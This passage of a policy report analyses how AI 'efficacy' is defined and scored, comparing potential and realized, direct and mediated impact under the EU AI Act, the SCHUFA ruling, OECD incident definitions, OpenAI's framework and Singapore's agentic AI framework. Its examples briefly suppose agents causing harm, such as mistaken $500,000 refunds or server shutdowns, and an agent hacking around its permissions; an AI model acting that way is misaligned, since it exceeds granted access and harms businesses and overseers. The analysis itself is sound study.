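Switching between direct and mediated impact moves systems by up to three levels in this table, while switching between potential and realized impact moves them by up to two. But half of the eight systems cannot act directly, so this sample makes the choice between direct and mediated impact look especially important. In a sample of trading agents and robots, the choice between potential and realized impact would probably matter more.

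The published order of AlphaGo, ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Waymo, from lowest to highest, also depends on the definition. If only direct impact counts, ChatGPT-3.5 drops below AlphaGo, because AlphaGo makes its own moves. ChatGPT-3.5 would then score E.0 on the matrix's scale. The other three could keep their scores if the physical column included unmediated digital action. If realized impact counts, including mediated effects, ChatGPT-3.5 could rank above Waymo given its actual audience.

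### One score or four

A single score is easier to use than four separate values, which will often leave it unclear which of two systems has more efficacy. But somebody has to decide how to combine the values into one score, and that decision may determine the ranking.

If a scorer counts mediated impact in the trading example and averages potential and realized impact with equal weights, the executing agent gets $10.5 million and the adviser $5.75 million. Potential impact mostly determines the average because its dollar amounts are much larger, so the adviser ranks first only if realized impact gets more than about 95 percent of the weight. With a weighted geometric mean, which depends on the ratios between the amounts, the threshold is only about 63 percent.

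Combining the levels in the table is even less reliable. If none counts as 0, low as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3, the four columns add up to 10 for Waymo and 6 for the large assistant. But this total counts direct effects twice, because they appear in both the direct-only columns and the columns that combine direct and mediated impact. Adding only the two columns that include mediated impact gives the assistant 6 and Waymo 5. Both methods also count the step from low to medium as equal to the step from medium to high, which the definitions of the levels don't justify.

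A scorer can avoid the double counting by reporting direct and mediated impact separately, each with a potential and a realized value. The adviser would then have a mediated impact of $10 million potential and $1.5 million realized, and the executing agent would have a direct impact of $20 million potential and $1 million realized. Readers who need a total can add the direct and mediated amounts, but they couldn't recover those amounts from a total alone.

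Many systems can still be ranked when the four values are reported separately. Waymo scores at least as high on every definition as each of the other systems except the large assistant, so no choice of weights could put any of those six above it. Weights matter only when comparing Waymo with the assistant. Separate values also let developers report only what they know. The developer of the restricted model may have tested what it could do without knowing what its 50 users have done with it, and can then report the potential impact and leave the realized impact blank. If it had to give a single score, it would have to guess the realized impact, and readers might not know that it had guessed.

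Staufer and colleagues' index uses a series of requirements instead of combining values, and these exclude most of the systems in the table. AlphaFold2, the monitor and the two chat assistants can't act through tools, as the index requires. AlphaGo and Waymo are too specialized, because the index accepts only general-purpose agents. The restricted model is excluded because the index leaves out limited pre-releases and products that a company uses only internally. Only a system like Claude with tools could qualify. These requirements make sense for a catalogue of agents that the public can use, but anyone who read it as a list of the AI systems with the most efficacy would miss Waymo and the large assistant.

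A single score is most defensible when its users all want to answer the same question. A firm setting a spending limit for its trading agent mainly needs to know the agent's potential direct impact. A researcher studying whether a chat assistant has changed how people vote needs to measure the assistant's realized mediated impact. Either can use a single score, as long as the definition appears next to it.

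## Which definitions laws and safety frameworks use

AI laws and safety frameworks seldom mention efficacy, but many of their rules depend on what a system can cause or has caused. Drafters must also decide whether to count effects that come about through people's actions. Both choices vary between provisions of the European Union's AI Act.

### The AI Act's definitions

The EU AI Act defines an AI system partly by its outputs, "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions that can influence physical or virtual environments" (official text, European Commission's *Article 3* page). The word "can" makes this a test of potential impact. Mediated impact counts too, because predictions and recommendations usually take effect through people. The threshold is so low that a traffic forecaster and ChatGPT-3.5, which has no tools, meet it as easily as a program that trades by itself.

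The Act has no separate category for mediated environments, so it doesn't have the gap in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's matrix. Under the Act, executing a trade counts as influencing a virtual environment whether or not a person takes part.

These definitions have applied since February 2025. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026, but it revised only one definition, that of a safety component, and added two for smaller companies. The definitions of an AI system, systemic risk and a serious incident remain in force unchanged.

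Systemic risk applies to general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chat assistants. Its definition has three parts:

- **Capability:** the risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", which "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models".
- **Impact:** the risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society.
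- **Spread:** the effects must be able to spread widely along the value chain, for example into products that other companies build on the model.

The first part concerns potential impact, but it compares a model with its rivals, so a model that matches the best one today may fall behind within a year even though it can do everything it could before. Another article of the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Treating computing power as the capability itself would be what Morriss calls the vehicle fallacy, but the presumption is easier to defend because developers can argue against it.

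The definition includes reach, which the efficacy matrix leaves out. Its second part covers both realized impact ("actual") and effects that have not happened yet. "Reasonably foreseeable" is narrower than potential impact because it excludes possible but far-fetched effects. It is closer to expected impact, as is the Act's general definition of risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity.

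### Influence on a decision

The Act classifies some systems as high-risk because of their intended use, such as recruitment or credit scoring. Article 6(3) exempts a system with such a use if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making", in the wording that LexBlog quotes. The system must also meet one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents by type.
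- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a letter.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
- It prepares for an assessment, for example by translating documents.

A system that profiles people cannot use the exemption, even if it meets one of these conditions.

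The exemption counts mediated impact, because a system can influence a decision only if somebody else makes it. But each condition concerns what the provider intends the system to do. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the intended purpose comes from the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documents. A summary of the guidelines on Mondaq adds that a system can be high-risk even if nobody has used it. The exemption therefore depends on potential impact in the circumstances the provider describes.

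This settles which circumstances to assume, but it also gives the provider a reason to describe them narrowly. The draft guidelines are meant to limit that. If a provider presents a general-purpose system as suitable for almost anything, its intended purpose includes high-risk uses, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding those uses in the terms of service does not change this if the provider's examples promote them.

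The conditions can also underestimate influence. Suppose a program translates witness statements for a judge who cannot read the originals. Translation seems like a preparatory task, but a mistranslated word could change the verdict. To measure mediated impact, a scorer would compare the verdict with the one the judge would have reached using a human translator, and the difference could be large.

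Putting a person in charge of the final decision does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk category. According to the law firm Freshfields, human involvement does not change the system's intended purpose, though it may support a claim that the system only does preparatory work. The draft guidelines also treat linked agents as one system if their joint outputs materially influence a decision, so a provider cannot avoid the classification by splitting an agent into parts that each contribute little.

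The 2026 amendments left the wording of the exemption unchanged but postponed the rules it belongs to, which will apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission published them in May 2026 as a draft for consultation.

### When a credit score is a decision

In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court examined how people actually use a system's output. The case concerns the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which the 2026 amendments to the AI Act do not change.

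A lender refused credit to a consumer on the basis of a SCHUFA score. According to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, the consumer asked SCHUFA to explain the logic behind the score and to erase data. SCHUFA described its method only in general terms and said that its clients, not SCHUFA, decided whom to lend to.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. SCHUFA's computers produced the score, but a bank made the lending decision, possibly with an employee involved. A court in Wiesbaden therefore asked whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

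In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union first read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's ability to pay. It then found that the calculation was automated, since SCHUFA produced the score by profiling. Finally, it found that the score itself affected the consumer significantly, because the Wiesbaden court had reported that a low score leads "in almost all cases" to a refusal (quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*).

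Under the ruling, in the text that Michalsons reproduces, the score is an automated decision only if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract. A lender that treats the score as one consideration among many, and often lends to people with low scores, probably does not draw strongly on it, so the same score can be an automated decision at one bank but not at another.

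The judges also had a practical reason for this reading. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank could not give one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The Court attributed an effect to the score even though the effect depended on another party's decision. Hart and Honoré's rule about intervening acts would normally prevent that attribution. The Court relied on what lenders do with scores, so its test is closest to realized impact with mediated effects included.

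However, the Court did not measure how often the score changed a bank's decision. Suppose a bank refuses 95 of 100 applicants with low scores. If it would have refused 60 of them anyway because of their incomes and debts, the score changed only 35 decisions. The ruling depends on how strongly the bank relies on the score, so nobody has to estimate how many applicants the bank would have refused without it. That makes the test easier to apply, but a score that merely repeated what banks already knew could seem more influential than it was.

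### Harm that happened and harm that could have

The AI Act's definition of a serious incident is the clearest use of realized impact. It covers an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

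The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains "directly or indirectly" with a version of the but-for test. An incident is a cause if, without it, "the harm in its concrete form would not have occurred", or probably would not have. The words "in its concrete form" may help the test handle preemption, as with the two agents that both tried to shut down a shop's server. A shutdown by agent A could count as a different concrete harm from a shutdown by agent B, in which case A's error would be a cause.

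In all the Commission's examples of indirect causes, the harm occurs through people or organizations. A program misreads a medical image and a physician gives the wrong treatment. A credit system wrongly flags someone as unreliable and a lender refuses the loan. Another program classifies a patient as low risk, and a doctor misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to find. Here the baseline is what the doctor would have done without the program. If the doctor would have missed the condition anyway, the program did not cause the harm.

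The draft guidance excludes incidents that result from users' unexpected errors or unexpected use of a system. Harm still counts if it results from a physician trusting a plausible but wrong analysis, because that trust is easy to foresee.

The amendments left this definition unchanged too. The duty in Article 73 to report serious incidents applies to high-risk systems, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk start in December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for regulated products. The duty will therefore have little practical effect before those dates. Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have a separate reporting duty.

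The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, which the Commission's guidance cites, distinguishes realized harm from potential harm. It defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. An AI hazard is an event in which the system could plausibly lead to such harm but has not done so. Both definitions include effects that occur through people.

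The refund agent mistakenly tried to pay a customer $500,000, and the payment failed only because the bank's system was down. This was a hazard, and it would have been an incident if the payment had gone through.

The word "plausibly" makes the definition of a hazard narrower than potential impact in the widest sense. The refund agent could perhaps bankrupt a national bank if enough other things went wrong, but that wouldn't count as a hazard without some reason to expect it. Hazards and incidents also include only harm, so a medical system that saved 1,000 lives and harmed nobody would have a large realized impact and no incidents.

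Some definitions also exclude effects that are not severe enough. Suppose an agent's faulty code stops shops from accepting cards for an hour. This could be an incident under the OECD's definition, which includes disruption of critical infrastructure and harm to property. Under the AI Act, a disruption of critical infrastructure must also be irreversible. The draft guidance gives the example of losing financial records that nobody can reconstruct, so an hour's outage would not normally qualify on that ground.

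### Capability with and without safeguards

AI developers use capability thresholds to classify models, usually before release, when there is no record of the models' effects. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI restricted the model's strongest cyber features to a small group of testers.

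In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a model reaches this level if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human intervention. It also reaches this level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a broad goal. Both criteria describe what a model could do with no further human decision, so the level measures potential direct impact.

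The same framework counts mediated impact for biological and chemical risks. A model can reach the High level if it could give novices meaningful help toward creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. This definition covers potential impact, so nobody needs to have used the model for this purpose, but the baseline requires a scorer to consider what a novice could have done without it. The laboratory trial with novices addressed a related question about realized impact by comparing what two groups had completed.

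OpenAI places Astra at the Critical level because of its capability, while restricted access limits what most people can do with it. If the restrictions worked perfectly and none of the testers attacked anything, the model's realized impact through cyberattacks would be zero, but it would still be a Critical model. The version that ordinary users can reach would also have less potential impact than the one the testers use. OpenAI's designation describes the underlying model, so anyone who took it as a score for both deployments would miss that difference.

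Under a provision that Regulation 2026/1744 added to the AI Act, a system's safeguards can determine whether it is banned. From 2 December 2026, the Act will prohibit companies from selling certain systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended for this purpose. It also covers systems that lack reasonable and adequate safeguards and whose capabilities or other features make such images "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without requiring significant technical modification".

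Under this second test, two companies could sell the same image model and only the one without adequate safeguards would break the law. The safeguards must account for foreseeable attempts to get around them, so a refusal that any common jailbreak defeats may not be enough. The test excludes attacks that require major technical changes to the system, such as substantial retraining. For this one harm, the EU has thus chosen how to score a model that refuses.

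A company that only uses such a system breaks this ban if it uses the system to make the images, but not just by having a system that could make them.

### Access and permitted actions

Singapore's government published a voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It covers an agent's deployment as well as its model: which data and outside systems the agent can access, whether it may only read them or also change them, and whether anyone can undo its actions. These criteria mostly measure the direct impact an agent could have with its present tools and permissions, which Sharkey and colleagues would call its contextual capabilities.

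Singapore's criteria can rank agents in the opposite order from a capability threshold. A model at OpenAI's Critical level that is only allowed to read one employee's calendar has little access and no permission to change anything. A much weaker model with authority to pay a company's bills could do more damage by Singapore's criteria. The difference is smaller if the calendar agent is good enough at hacking to get around its permissions.

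The rules fit the four definitions roughly as follows. Several have extra conditions, such as a minimum level of harm.

| Rule | Closest definition | What decides the placing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act: AI system | Potential, direct and mediated | Outputs that "can influence" an environment |
| AI Act: systemic risk | Potential or realized, direct and mediated | Capabilities, and "actual or reasonably foreseeable" effects |
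| AI Act: exemption from high-risk status | Potential, direct and mediated | Material influence on a decision, given the intended purpose |
| AI Act: ban on selling certain image generators | Potential, direct only | What the system can foreseeably generate despite its safeguards |
| AI Act: serious incident | Realized, direct and mediated | Harm that the system "directly or indirectly" caused |
| GDPR after the SCHUFA judgment | Realized, direct and mediated | Whether the lender "draws strongly" on the score |
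| OECD: AI incident | Realized, direct and mediated | Harm that happened |
| OECD: AI hazard | Potential, direct and mediated | Harm that could plausibly happen |
| OpenAI: Critical cyber level | Potential, direct only | What the model could do without human intervention |
| Singapore: agentic AI | Mostly potential, direct only | Access and permitted actions |

None of these rules uses realized direct impact alone, probably because it makes little difference to someone who has been harmed whether a person passed on the system's error. An incident rule that covered only direct effects would also omit most harm from medical and credit systems, which usually advise a person who then acts.

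### One credit agent under two rules

Suppose an agent collects loan applicants' financial records, calculates a score for each applicant and sends it to a lender. The agent cannot change anything in the lender's systems. In a year, 1,000 applicants receive low scores, and the lender's staff refuse 950 of them.

Under the SCHUFA judgment, the agent's scores would probably be automated decisions, because the lender draws strongly on them. By Singapore's criteria, the agent would rank near the bottom for its permitted actions, since it only reads and reports. Its access to private records would count against it, but mainly because it could expose them.

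Now suppose the lender lets the agent reject low-scoring applicants by itself. The agent's potential impact rises sharply under Singapore's criteria, because it can refuse loans as well as read records. Its position under the judgment hardly changes, because its scores already determined the outcome in nearly all of these cases.

If the lender instead keeps the agent's access and permitted actions the same but tells staff to give more weight to other evidence, staff might refuse only 400 of the 1,000. The scores might then no longer be automated decisions. Singapore's criteria measure what the agent could do without a further human decision, whereas the judgment depends on what lenders do with its scores.
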